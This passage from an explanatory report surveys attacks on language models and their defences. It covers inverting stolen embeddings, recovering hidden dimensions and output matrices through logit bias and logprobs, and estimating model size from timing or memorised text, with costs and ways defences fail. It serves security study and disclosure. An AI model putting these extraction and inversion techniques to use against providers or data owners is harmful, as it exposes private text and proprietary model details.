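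On ten datasets, with 100 queries each, the effect on NDCG@10 ranged from a loss of 0.075 to a gain of 0.038. Feng and colleagues measured reconstruction with ROUGE-1, which counts the single words two texts share. Without protection, Vec2Text's reconstructions averaged 91 out of 100. The average was 40 with noise at 0.01 and 27 with SHAQ. When the attacker knew how SHAQ worked and had the same language model, the score with SHAQ rose to 34.

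SHAQ changes which text the attacker gets back, but doesn't prevent inversion. The shadow queries have an average ROUGE-1 of 28 with their documents, so a score of 27 is about what an attacker would get by recovering a shadow query perfectly. A shadow query can also be just as sensitive as the document. For the note about Anna Keller, the language model might well write "Why was Anna Keller admitted with chest pain?", which shares few words with the note but reveals the patient and the symptom. On average, 65% of a document's tokens appeared in its ten queries.

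SHAQ is therefore better at protecting a document's wording than its facts. It also needs ten times as many vectors, and a language model must process every document. It does not protect users' questions, whose embeddings still go to the database host.

### Encryption and access control

Encryption avoids the conflict between search and privacy if the owner keeps the key, because the stored data then has no usable geometry. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that encrypts the stored vectors, and its tests include running Vec2Text on them. When a small language model decoded encrypted vectors, it produced grammatical text unrelated to the original. Random vectors also produced grammatical text, and decoding the same random vector repeatedly gave text with quite different meanings. Fluent output therefore doesn't show that inversion has worked.

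Ordinary encryption protects stored embeddings from someone who steals the disk, but not from the server's operator if the server decrypts the vectors to compare them with a query. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it requires much more computation. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that look up documents for a language model, lists retrieval with homomorphic encryption among the available defences, along with access control.

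Access control means deciding who may query the database, which documents each person's search can return, and who can export the vectors. It doesn't change the vectors, so search quality stays the same. But it offers no protection once someone has copied the database, or against a hosting provider that already has the vectors.

| Defence | What it protects against | Cost | Result against an attacker who knows of it |
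|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (0.01) | Inverters trained on clean embeddings | 2% of search quality | DAEI recovers much of the text |
| 8-bit quantisation | Inverters trained on unrounded embeddings | Almost none | Not tested |
| SPARSE (ε = 10) | Recovery of listed words | 12% of usefulness on STS12, 30% on FiQA | Reduced leakage, but no test with a denoiser |
| Secret scaling | Attackers who don't normalise | None | Fails |
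| SHAQ | Recovery of a document's wording | Ten vectors per document, and some search quality on certain datasets | ROUGE-1 rises from 27 to 34 |
| Encryption | Anyone without the key | Slow if the server has to search without decrypting | Depends on the key, not on hiding the method |
| Access control | Users without permission | No loss of search quality | No help once the vectors are stolen |

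### Is an embedding personal data?

Morris and colleagues argue that organisations should protect embeddings "technically and perhaps legally" in the same way as the original text. In the European Union, an embedding's legal protection depends largely on whether it counts as personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology.

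The EU Court of Justice clarified this test in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB, a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the agency that deals with failing banks. The Board had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Only the Board could match the codes to people. The Court held that such data is not automatically personal data for every recipient, because that depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. But the Board could identify them, so it had to tell them in advance who might receive their comments.

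The case's reasoning can be applied to embeddings, although the case was not about them. A hospital that has the original notes can match every vector to a patient, so for the hospital the vectors are personal data. For an outside host, that depends on whether it could realistically recover identifying text. Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names from short clinical notes, which makes it hard to deny that a host could do so if it can query the same embedding model. A host that has only vectors from an unknown private model has a better argument that it could not, since the attacks that work in that situation recover mostly topics.

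The answer can also change over time. In 2023, a company could have cited the Vec2Text paper's figures as evidence that noise made its embeddings unreadable. DAEI has since made that argument much weaker, although the stored vectors are the same.

European regulators have taken a similar approach to AI models. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it is insignificant. By that standard, a company would need evidence that inversion fails before calling its embeddings anonymous, even though they are lists of numbers.

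In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation does. This would mainly help database hosts and would change little for the hospital.

### Security guidance and real breaches

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used security guidance, includes "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications. The entry covers inversion, leaks between customers who share a database, and documents planted to manipulate the answers. OWASP mostly recommends ordinary access control, such as checking permissions on every search, separating different groups' data, vetting documents before adding them and logging what the system retrieves.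 These measures make theft less likely but do not make a stolen vector harder to invert.

None of the defence papers discussed here cites a real breach in which someone inverted stolen embeddings. Their evidence comes from experiments on public or research datasets. The lack of cited breaches is only weak reassurance, because a victim would detect at most the original theft. The thief can invert the copied vectors long afterwards without touching the victim's systems again. If the thief checked guesses with a commercial embedding service, the provider would have a record of the queries but might have no reason to connect them with the theft.

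## Finding a model's hidden dimension and last layer through an API

Attacks on embeddings recover what a person wrote, but a language model's outputs can also reveal facts about the model itself, whatever the prompts. In early 2024, two teams independently used ordinary paid API access to measure the hidden dimension of OpenAI models whose design the company had kept secret. One team also recovered the output matrix of two of these models, up to an ambiguity that no outsider can remove.

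### Why logits lie in a small space

Let d be the hidden dimension. The final hidden state h then has d entries, h₁, h₂ and so on, and the output matrix W has d columns, c₁, c₂ and so on. Each column has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a matrix by a vector means adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by one entry of the vector:

z = Wh = h₁c₁ + h₂c₂ + … (d terms in total)

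The columns are the same for every prompt and only the weights change, so every logit vector the model can produce is a combination of the same d columns. The logit vectors therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions. They span exactly d dimensions if no column is a combination of the others and the hidden states do not all lie in a space of fewer than d dimensions.

For example, take a toy model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. The rows of its output matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its columns are (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

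| Final hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 3) |

The third logit vector is the second minus the first. Someone who sees only the right-hand column can notice this without knowing anything about W or h. The first two vectors point in different directions, so the space has at least two dimensions, and no further prompt will add a third dimension.

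The third token's logit is also always the sum of the first two, and the fourth token's is always the first minus the second. Four numbers picked at random would almost never satisfy both equations. Finlayson and colleagues therefore propose identifying models by the space of logits that satisfy these equations, which they call the model's image.

Real APIs return logprobs instead of logits, but the result still holds if we subtract each list's average to remove the unknown constant. This has the same effect as subtracting each column's average from that column of W, so the new lists are still combinations of d fixed columns. In the toy model, the three lists become (−0.25, 0.75, 1.75, −2.25), (0.5, −1.5, 1.5, −0.5) and (0.75, −2.25, −0.25, 1.75), and the third is still the second minus the first.

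### Counting dimensions in noisy data

With exact numbers, an outsider could collect outputs until each new one was a linear combination of the earlier ones, then count the independent ones. But computers round their results, and a tiny error can push a vector slightly out of the space it belongs to. An exact test would then treat that vector as independent, so the count would keep rising.

A standard calculation called singular value decomposition solves this problem. It finds perpendicular directions that describe a set of vectors and gives each direction a number, called a singular value, that measures how far the vectors extend along it. For the three logit vectors in the table, the singular values are 6.71, 3.87 and 0. If an error changes the last logit from 3 to 3.01, they become 6.71, 3.88 and 0.003. The vectors now strictly span three dimensions, but the third value is over a thousand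 times smaller than the second, so we can easily guess that the true number is two.

Carlini and colleagues also look for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values. They need outputs from more than d prompts, because fewer than d vectors cannot span a d-dimensional space. When they tested Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of large singular values rose with every prompt they added until it reached 2,048, then stayed there. They need the logits of only slightly more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary, which makes the dimension much cheaper to measure than the full output matrix.

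The method's estimate of the hidden dimension was exact or off by one for five of the six open-weight models tested, including LLaMA 65B, which has a hidden dimension of 8,192. Quantising LLaMA 7B to 8-bit or 4-bit weights did not change the result.

The exception was GPT-2 Small. Its hidden states have 768 entries, but the method reported 757. Carlini and colleagues examined the final hidden states directly, across 10,000 prompts, and again found only 757 directions. When they ran the model with more precise arithmetic, all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were far weaker than the rest. At the model's usual precision, rounding errors hide these weak directions. The method therefore counts the directions a model noticeably uses, which can be slightly fewer than the entries in its hidden state.

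Singular values can also reveal which of two normalization steps, LayerNorm or RMSNorm, a model applies just before the output matrix. LayerNorm, which many models use, subtracts the average from the hidden state and so removes one direction. The model then adds a learned vector, which normally restores that direction. If an outsider subtracts the average output from all the outputs, the learned vector cancels and the measured dimension falls by one. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average from the hidden state, so the measured dimension stays the same. Carlini and colleagues used this difference to show that two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, used LayerNorm.

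### Rebuilding the logits that an API hides

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens. But it also let customers set a logit bias, which at the time changed the returned logprobs.

Suppose the tokens "noon", "six" and "dawn" have logits 2, 1 and 0, and an API lists only the top two, which leaves out "dawn". If a customer adds 3 to the logit of "dawn", it appears at the top of the list with a logprob 1 higher than that of "noon". Subtracting the 3 shows that the original logit of "dawn" is 2 lower than that of "noon". Adding the 3 also reduces every other token's probability, since the probabilities must add up to 1, but this normalization shifts the logprobs of both listed tokens by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap between them.

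The same reasoning applies to every token in the vocabulary, so an attacker can in principle combine partial lists into a complete logit vector, apart from the usual unknown constant. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the best version recovered logits to about 23 bits of precision, more than enough to find the drop in the singular values.

Anyone who already knows the model's image can rebuild an output vector with fewer queries. In the toy model, the first two logits determine the other two. In a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, about 4,096 logits determine the remaining 96,000 or so. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one person could find the image, which takes many queries, and share it. Everyone else would then need roughly a twenty-fifth as many queries for each new output.

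### Measurements of OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that the hidden dimensions they found were all correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
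| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They published the first three numbers because OpenAI had retired those models, but kept the gpt-3.5-turbo numbers secret at OpenAI's request. The abstract's figure of under $2,000 for extracting the gpt-3.5-turbo output matrix applies to the instruct version. Extracting the chat version's matrix would have cost four times as much.

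The paper contradicts itself about how many output matrices the team recovered. One sentence reports success on all five models, but the notes to the results say the team skipped the last three to protect the weights, and the abstract claims recovery only for ada and babbage. For those two, the recovered weights had typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after the team corrected for the unavoidable ambiguity. By comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in the team's tests on open models.

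Finlayson and colleagues studied another version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, in February 2024. The API sometimes gave slightly different answers to identical requests, possibly because several copies of the model were running on different hardware, so the researchers had to work out which answers belonged together. They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. When they had run the same analysis on Pythia models with hidden dimensions from 512 to 1,024, the drop came exactly at the hidden dimension.

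They nevertheless guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and because corrupted outputs can add dimensions but never remove any. With 504 corrupted outputs, a 4,096-dimensional model would appear to have 4,600 dimensions.

A hidden dimension of 4,096 is possible, but only if about one output in twelve was corrupted, and the paper gives no direct evidence of so many errors. The argument from powers of two is also weak, because many models have hidden dimensions that aren't powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions, GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and two of the LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656. A hidden dimension of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fit the data with hardly any corruption. The measurement therefore supports an upper bound of about 4,650 better than it supports an exact value of 4,096.

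The numbers that Carlini and colleagues withheld might have settled the question, although they were for different versions of the model. Outsiders can probably no longer repeat either experiment, since OpenAI's API reference lists shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 23 October 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125.

### What "up to symmetries" leaves unknown

Carlini and colleagues describe the output matrix they recovered as correct "up to symmetries". This means that they found WG instead of W, where G is an unknown d × d matrix that has an inverse. The outputs alone can't reveal G, because multiplying the hidden state by the inverse of G cancels it:

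(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

In the toy model, if the rows of G are (1, 1) and (0, 1), the rows of the output matrix change from (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0). The hidden state (1, 2) becomes (−1, 2). The logits are still (1, 2, 3, −1), so both versions describe the model's outputs equally well.

The vectors for the first two tokens are at right angles in the original matrix but 45 degrees apart in the new one. Someone who has only WG therefore can't tell which tokens the model represents as similar.

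More queries would not help. Carlini and colleagues prove that a developer could give a standard transformer a different output matrix and adjust the other layers to match, and the model would still give identical outputs for every prompt.

However, G is more limited than this example suggests. The normalisation step before the output matrix fixes the length of the hidden state, so G must also preserve lengths, which only rotations and reflections do. In principle, an outsider could use this to recover W up to a rotation or reflection. Because these also preserve angles, the result would show which tokens have similar vectors. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, the length constraint would cut the number of unknown values from about 16.8 million to 8.4 million.

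Carlini and colleagues have a method for this, but the computation can grow with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so doubling that dimension could multiply the computation by 64. They tried the method only on a model with 14 million parameters. The fixed length also means that the logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, which *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes using to verify where an output came from.

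Quantised weights might remove the ambiguity altogether, because a wrong choice of G would almost never put every weight on one of the few values that 4 or 8 bits allow. But no efficient way to find the right G is known in general, and Carlini and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

Some facts hold for every choice of G. In the toy model, the first token's logit is always the average of the third and fourth tokens' logits, so it can never be higher than both. Finlayson and colleagues note that large models may also contain tokens that can never have the highest logit, and that outsiders could find them from the image alone.

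### What the last layer doesn't give

The output matrix is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model's weights. It turns a final hidden state into logits, but computing that hidden state from a prompt requires all the other layers, so someone who has only the output matrix can't generate text with it.

The method doesn't work directly on the next layer down, because it depends on the last step being one matrix multiplication, and the layers below contain nonlinear functions. In their post about the paper, Carlini and colleagues say that even a single nonlinearity would break the attack, and that a direct extension to the whole model is unlikely.

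A rival who wanted a working copy would do better to train a new model on the original's answers, which doesn't require the output matrix. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the matrix, and leave open whether attacks like theirs are a greater threat than this kind of copying. They suggest that attackers might use the matrix to make other attacks more effective, or to check whether a company's fine-tuning service changes the last layer, but they tested neither idea.

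The hidden dimension gives a rough idea of a model's total size, but it doesn't reveal the number of layers. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are that size. If only some of its weights were active for each token, as in a mixture-of-experts model, its total parameter count could have been much higher.

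### How Google and OpenAI changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs of commercial models. They built a working version in November and notified the vulnerable providers in December. After the usual 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The team published only after these changes. They also deleted the data they had collected from OpenAI's models. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

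Both companies restricted the use of logit bias with logprobs. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user soon reported that logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user noted that the API could now list the 20 most likely tokens instead of five. But customers could no longer use logit bias to bring other tokens into the list.

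This made the attack more expensive but didn't prevent it. A bias can still change which token the model chooses, and whether it does depends on the gaps between the logits, so the output text still contains some information about those gaps. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about ten times as much when customers can't combine the two settings. More than a year after the change, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still described OpenAI's API as letting users work out the logprobs of tokens they chose.

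Providers have since tightened access further. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) states that the queries behind the 2024 attack are no longer available for major models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers have removed logit bias and return only one logprob per generated token, though rougher estimates of a model's size are still possible. OpenAI is at least a partial exception, since its help page still listed logit bias as available for some models in December 2026.

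Logit bias may leak information even when an API returns only text. Ordinary methods can't determine a constant added to every logit, because in exact arithmetic the logits 2, 1, 0 are indistinguishable from 7, 6, 5. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found a way to recover this constant from rounding errors. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so adding the same bias to 2 and to 7 can produce different rounding errors, which sometimes change which token has the highest logit.

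Chen and Gong tested this on 11 publicly available models. In a separate experiment, they recovered a small model's complete output layer from its chosen tokens alone, again up to an unknown G. They also describe how to fix the rounding leak by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias. Outsiders could still learn the gaps between the logits.

### Other defences and their costs

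Both 2024 papers discuss ways to prevent the attack or make it harder.

| Defence | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents the 2024 attacks | Customers can't use it to steer or constrain the model's text |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Prevents the attack | Customers can block words but not make them slightly more or less likely |
| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | Keeps users from learning enough logits for each prompt | The provider has to track requests across all accounts, which is a privacy risk |
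| Detect suspicious patterns of requests | May catch some attackers | Researchers have often found ways around similar systems |
| Add dimensions filled with random noise | Makes the model look wider than it is | Slightly noisy outputs |
| Add a nonlinear step and a larger last layer | Logits no longer lie in a d-dimensional space | Over 10 billion extra weights for a vocabulary of 100,000 |
| Use a design without the low-dimensional limit | Prevents the attack completely | The developer has to train a new model |

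Adding dimensions filled with noise can hide a model's true hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues added 256 of them to GPT-2 Small, and its singular values then indicated a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768. The extra dimensions have to be weak enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, but strong enough to pass as real in the singular values.

A provider could also add noise directly to the logits. Random noise points in every direction, so each noisy output adds a new dimension and the sharp drop in the singular values disappears. But an attacker who sends the same prompt many times can average out noise that changes with every request. In Boyle and colleagues' experiments, this defense started to fail after about 40 repetitions. Adding the same noise to every prompt doesn't work either, because it shifts the whole space without making it noticeably larger.

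Boyle and colleagues therefore use a secret key to calculate noise from the final hidden state. The noise differs between prompts but stays the same when a prompt is repeated, so averaging repeated queries does not remove it.

They also tried to preserve the model's quality by sorting the noise so that the most likely tokens got the largest additions and stayed in the same order. But for Mistral-7B, the sorted noise surprisingly revealed the hidden dimension of 4,096, even after they had removed the original logits. The order of the tokens alone evidently contains enough of the low-dimensional structure to reveal the dimension.

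The version they recommend first passes the logits through the softplus function, which keeps their order but compresses the low ones, and then adds secret noise to a quarter of them. It withstood every attack they tried and lowered Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, only from 57.8% to 56.6%. Secret noise without softplus lowered the score to 55.3%, and the strongest noise they tested lowered it to 44.8%.

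These scores understate how much the defence degrades the model's output. MMLU mostly depends on which answer the model ranks first, and softplus leaves the ranking almost intact but changes the probabilities far more. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the protected model's probabilities were 0.50 away from the original ones, compared with 0.14 for the same noise without softplus. A customer who pays for logprobs would get badly distorted numbers. Boyle and colleagues also tested text quality with settings that almost always pick the most likely token, so the results don't show how the defence would affect more varied sampling.

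### A flaw or a feature?

The two 2024 papers agree on the mathematics and agree that the last layer is of little use to an attacker, but they disagree about what providers should do. Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a security problem. Nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model, and they worry that later attacks will recover more. They conclude that a seemingly harmless API setting can expose a secret, so providers should design APIs with security in mind.

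Finlayson and colleagues argue that the benefits outweigh the harms and providers don't need to change their APIs. Without the weights or the provider's help, customers could use the image to check whether a provider has quietly replaced a model, or whether a company is selling access to an open-weight model whose licence forbids it. Knowing the hidden dimension wouldn't let a competitor rebuild the model or improve its own, and removing logit bias would hurt customers who use it for ordinary purposes.

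Finlayson and colleagues' argument is strongest on the hidden dimension, but they give little weight to a more serious harm. The image makes complete lists of logprobs much cheaper to obtain, and other people can use those lists to copy the model or reconstruct hidden prompts. They reply that both threats already existed and that their method only makes them more efficient. But a roughly 25-fold saving could make a prohibitively expensive attack practical, and the people whose prompts are at risk are not the ones who benefit from checking the model.

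A provider could give approved auditors full logprobs and show the public less. That would protect prompts better, but the auditors would depend on the company they were checking and would have to trust that the logprobs came from the model its customers use.

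## Estimating a model's size when the API returns little

The 2024 attacks relied on logit bias and usually found the hidden dimension exactly. Providers have since restricted logit bias and logprobs, and researchers have looked for methods that need less access. One uses a single logprob per generated token and the server's response time, and two others use only the text of the answers. All three are much less precise than the 2024 attacks.

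### What the APIs return today

OpenAI's newer models return logprobs only with reasoning turned off. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked logprobs since o1-preview, which came out in September 2024. A developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that, even with reasoning off, logprobs disappeared when the answer had to follow a fixed data format.

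| Model | Logprobs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Yes |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Yes with reasoning off, but developers reported errors on some requests |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Yes with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| Gemini 3.X models | No |

The models in the first row will soon be gone, since OpenAI lists a shutdown date of 14 January 2027 for both.

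Ellis and colleagues assume that a modern API returns at least one logprob per generated token. The APIs for several of the strongest models now return less than that, so the method described next could not measure those models' hidden dimensions.

### Comparing the tokens that prompts share

Ellis and colleagues published their method, NightVision, in July 2026. Like the 2024 attacks, it counts the independent directions in a model's outputs. This requires a table with a row for each prompt, a column for each token and no empty cells. When an API returns only the logprob of the generated token, each request fills in one cell. But the model picks tokens at random, so repeating a prompt fills in more of its row.

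Suppose the API returns logprobs for "noon", "six" and "dawn" on the first prompt, for "noon", "dawn" and "ten" on the second, and for all four tokens on the third. Only "noon" and "dawn" have logprobs for all three prompts, so they form what the paper calls the common set. Dropping the second prompt would add "six" to the set. NightVision removes prompts and tokens until every remaining prompt has a logprob for every remaining token. To measure a hidden dimension of 4,096, it needs thousands of prompts that share more than 4,096 tokens.

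Most of the effort goes into waiting for unlikely tokens to appear, so the researchers use prompts unlike ordinary text, which spread the model's predictions over more tokens. For one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability, compared with 95% for a more predictable prompt.

The table is also noisier than the 2024 tables. In those, the singular values dropped sharply at the hidden dimension, but here the values decline smoothly, so NightVision has to look for a bend in the curve.

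Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. The average error in the hidden dimension was 23%. Four estimates were exact, and 12 were within 10%. The worst errors, between 49% and 64%, were on models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. Llama-3.1-8B has a hidden dimension of 4,096, but even with the largest budget the bend appeared between 1,655 and 3,077. The researchers suggest they had not collected enough tokens, in which case the method can give only a lower bound.

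The average error was just 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The researchers suspect that this design makes the hidden dimension easier to detect. However, all the mixture-of-experts models tested had hidden dimensions of 2,048 or less, and small dimensions are easier to measure in any model, so the result may not hold for large commercial mixture-of-experts models.

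### What the response time adds

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can generate the first token, and this takes longer if the model has more layers. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model with L layers and hidden dimension d, Ellis and colleagues estimate the response time as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

Here β depends mostly on the hardware and software, and α stands for fixed delays. The ℓ² comes from attention, in which the model compares each token with the ones before it, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Each comparison takes about d multiplications, and every layer repeats the comparisons.

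The rest of each layer handles tokens separately, in time proportional to ℓd². Attention therefore takes up most of the time only if the prompt is long compared with d. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's formula puts the crossover at about 16,000 tokens. Estimates for two Granite models had large errors for this reason, because the models accept only 4,096 tokens. The relation also fails for small models, where other work takes more time than attention. Below three billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count were often over 100%.

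The researchers find β and α by timing open models whose depth and width they know, then solve the equation for L. But the response time depends on L and d only through their product, so if the estimate of d is 20% too low, the estimate of L will be 25% too high.

The parameter count then follows from the usual proportions of a Llama-style model. Its layers have about 13Ld² parameters, and its input and output matrices have another 2Vd, where L is the number of layers, d is the hidden dimension and V is the vocabulary size. This gives the correct total of 8.03 billion for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,048, it gives 3.2 billion, which is close to the 3.4 billion parameters the model uses for each token but far below its total of 30.5 billion. The researchers use a model's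 real proportions when they know them, but an outsider studying a secret design would not know them.

When the hidden dimension was already known, the average error in depth and parameter count was about 53% for models with more than three billion parameters. When NightVision used its own estimate of the hidden dimension and a budget of about 800 billion tokens, the average errors were about 40% for hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. Oddly, depth was more accurate with the estimated hidden dimension than with the true one, possibly because the two averages cover different sets of models.

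### The cost of NightVision

When NightVision got within 30% of the true hidden dimension, it typically needed between 10^11 and 10^12 tokens, with a median of about 4 × 10^11. This was 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the logit-bias attack needed.

APIYI, which resells API access, lists a promotional price for OpenAI's Sol of $4 for input and $20 for output, presumably per million tokens. At $4 per million, the median budget would cost $1.6 million, and output, which is about one token in 40, would add roughly $200,000. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues paid $200 to measure gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct exactly. The median budget also requires about 10 billion separate requests, which would take more than three years at 100 a second. Ellis and colleagues assume no discount for repeated text and say more efficient methods may exist.

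The timing part is cheap by comparison. It uses about 10 million tokens, or $40 at the same input price.

Ellis and colleagues tested no commercial models. They ran each open model on a single graphics processor and timed one request at a time, whereas a commercial service may split a model across many processors and handle many customers at once. Calibrating on one type of processor and testing on another still gave errors of about 50%, but the procedure needs timings from other models on the target's platform. Qwen3.5 models, which in some layers use a form of attention that takes less compute, needed a different value of β.

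OpenAI also offers faster and slower service for the same model and reuses stored computations for repeated prompts, so the response time can change even when the model hasn't. The common set could also be harder to collect. A developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* believed that some GPT-5 models never generated the least likely tokens, which make up the last 2% of the probability.

### Completing famous texts

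Almost every large training set contains *Alice in Wonderland*, probably many times, and larger models tend to reproduce it more accurately. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses this tendency to estimate a model's size from its output text alone.

The test takes short fragments from 37 popular works, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asks the model for the next word. The model's accuracy on each work, at several fragment lengths, gives a list of 444 numbers. (Half of them subtract its accuracy on four obscure texts.) A standard statistical method reduces the list to the one score, z, that best separates the models. Nikolić then fits a curve to 19 dense open-weight models, which use all their weights for every token:

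N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z) billion parameters

Each extra point of z raises the estimate by 86%. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the other 18, every prediction was within a factor of two of the model's actual size. Halving the estimate therefore gives a cautious lower bound.

A second bound comes from comparing models directly. If an unknown model is consistently more accurate across the texts than an open model with 405 billion parameters, the unknown model is estimated to have at least 405 billion. Among the dense models, about nine in ten of these estimates were right. Nikolić reports the higher of the two bounds.

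Nikolić tried the method on 16 mixture-of-experts models and got lower bounds between 11% and 86% of their true sizes. All were valid, but some were far too low. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model cannot perform better than a dense model with the same total size. Yet the estimate for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, was 302 billion before it was halved as a safety margin. Without the halving, that bound would have been too high, so the argument may not be reliable.

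### Counting facts

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. For example, if a university could have been founded in any of 500 years, its founding year takes about 9 bits to specify, so storing it takes four to five parameters. Better reasoning doesn't reduce this number, because a model cannot work out the year from other facts.

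Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates size with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest include naming the research field of little-cited computer scientists. The overall score A is the average share of correct answers across the levels, and Li relates it to the parameter count N by

A = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + c

where c is a constant. A tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. In the other direction, a model that scores five points higher gets an estimate twice as large, so small changes in the score matter a lot.

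Li calibrated this method on 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. Some errors were much larger. The method put Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

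The paper's first version became well known for estimating that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers reran the analysis for a blog post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, and found two main problems. About 9% of the questions had ambiguous or wrong answers. Also, contrary to the paper, the code set a level's score to zero whenever deductions for wrong answers would have made it negative. Small models guess wrongly more often, so this floor mostly raised their scores and made the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model. With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

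In a reply to the post, Li said that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days. Estimates of GPT-5.5's size ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and calibration models used. Li concluded that, for now, the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

The revised paper removes the questions it found to be ambiguous and no longer deducts points for wrong answers. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval reflects only how widely open models scatter around one fitted line. It does not account for the choice of scoring rule, and only two of the calibration models have more than about a trillion parameters.

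### Why the estimates disagree

The table compares the two text-only methods on some closed models.

| Model | Li's estimate | 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
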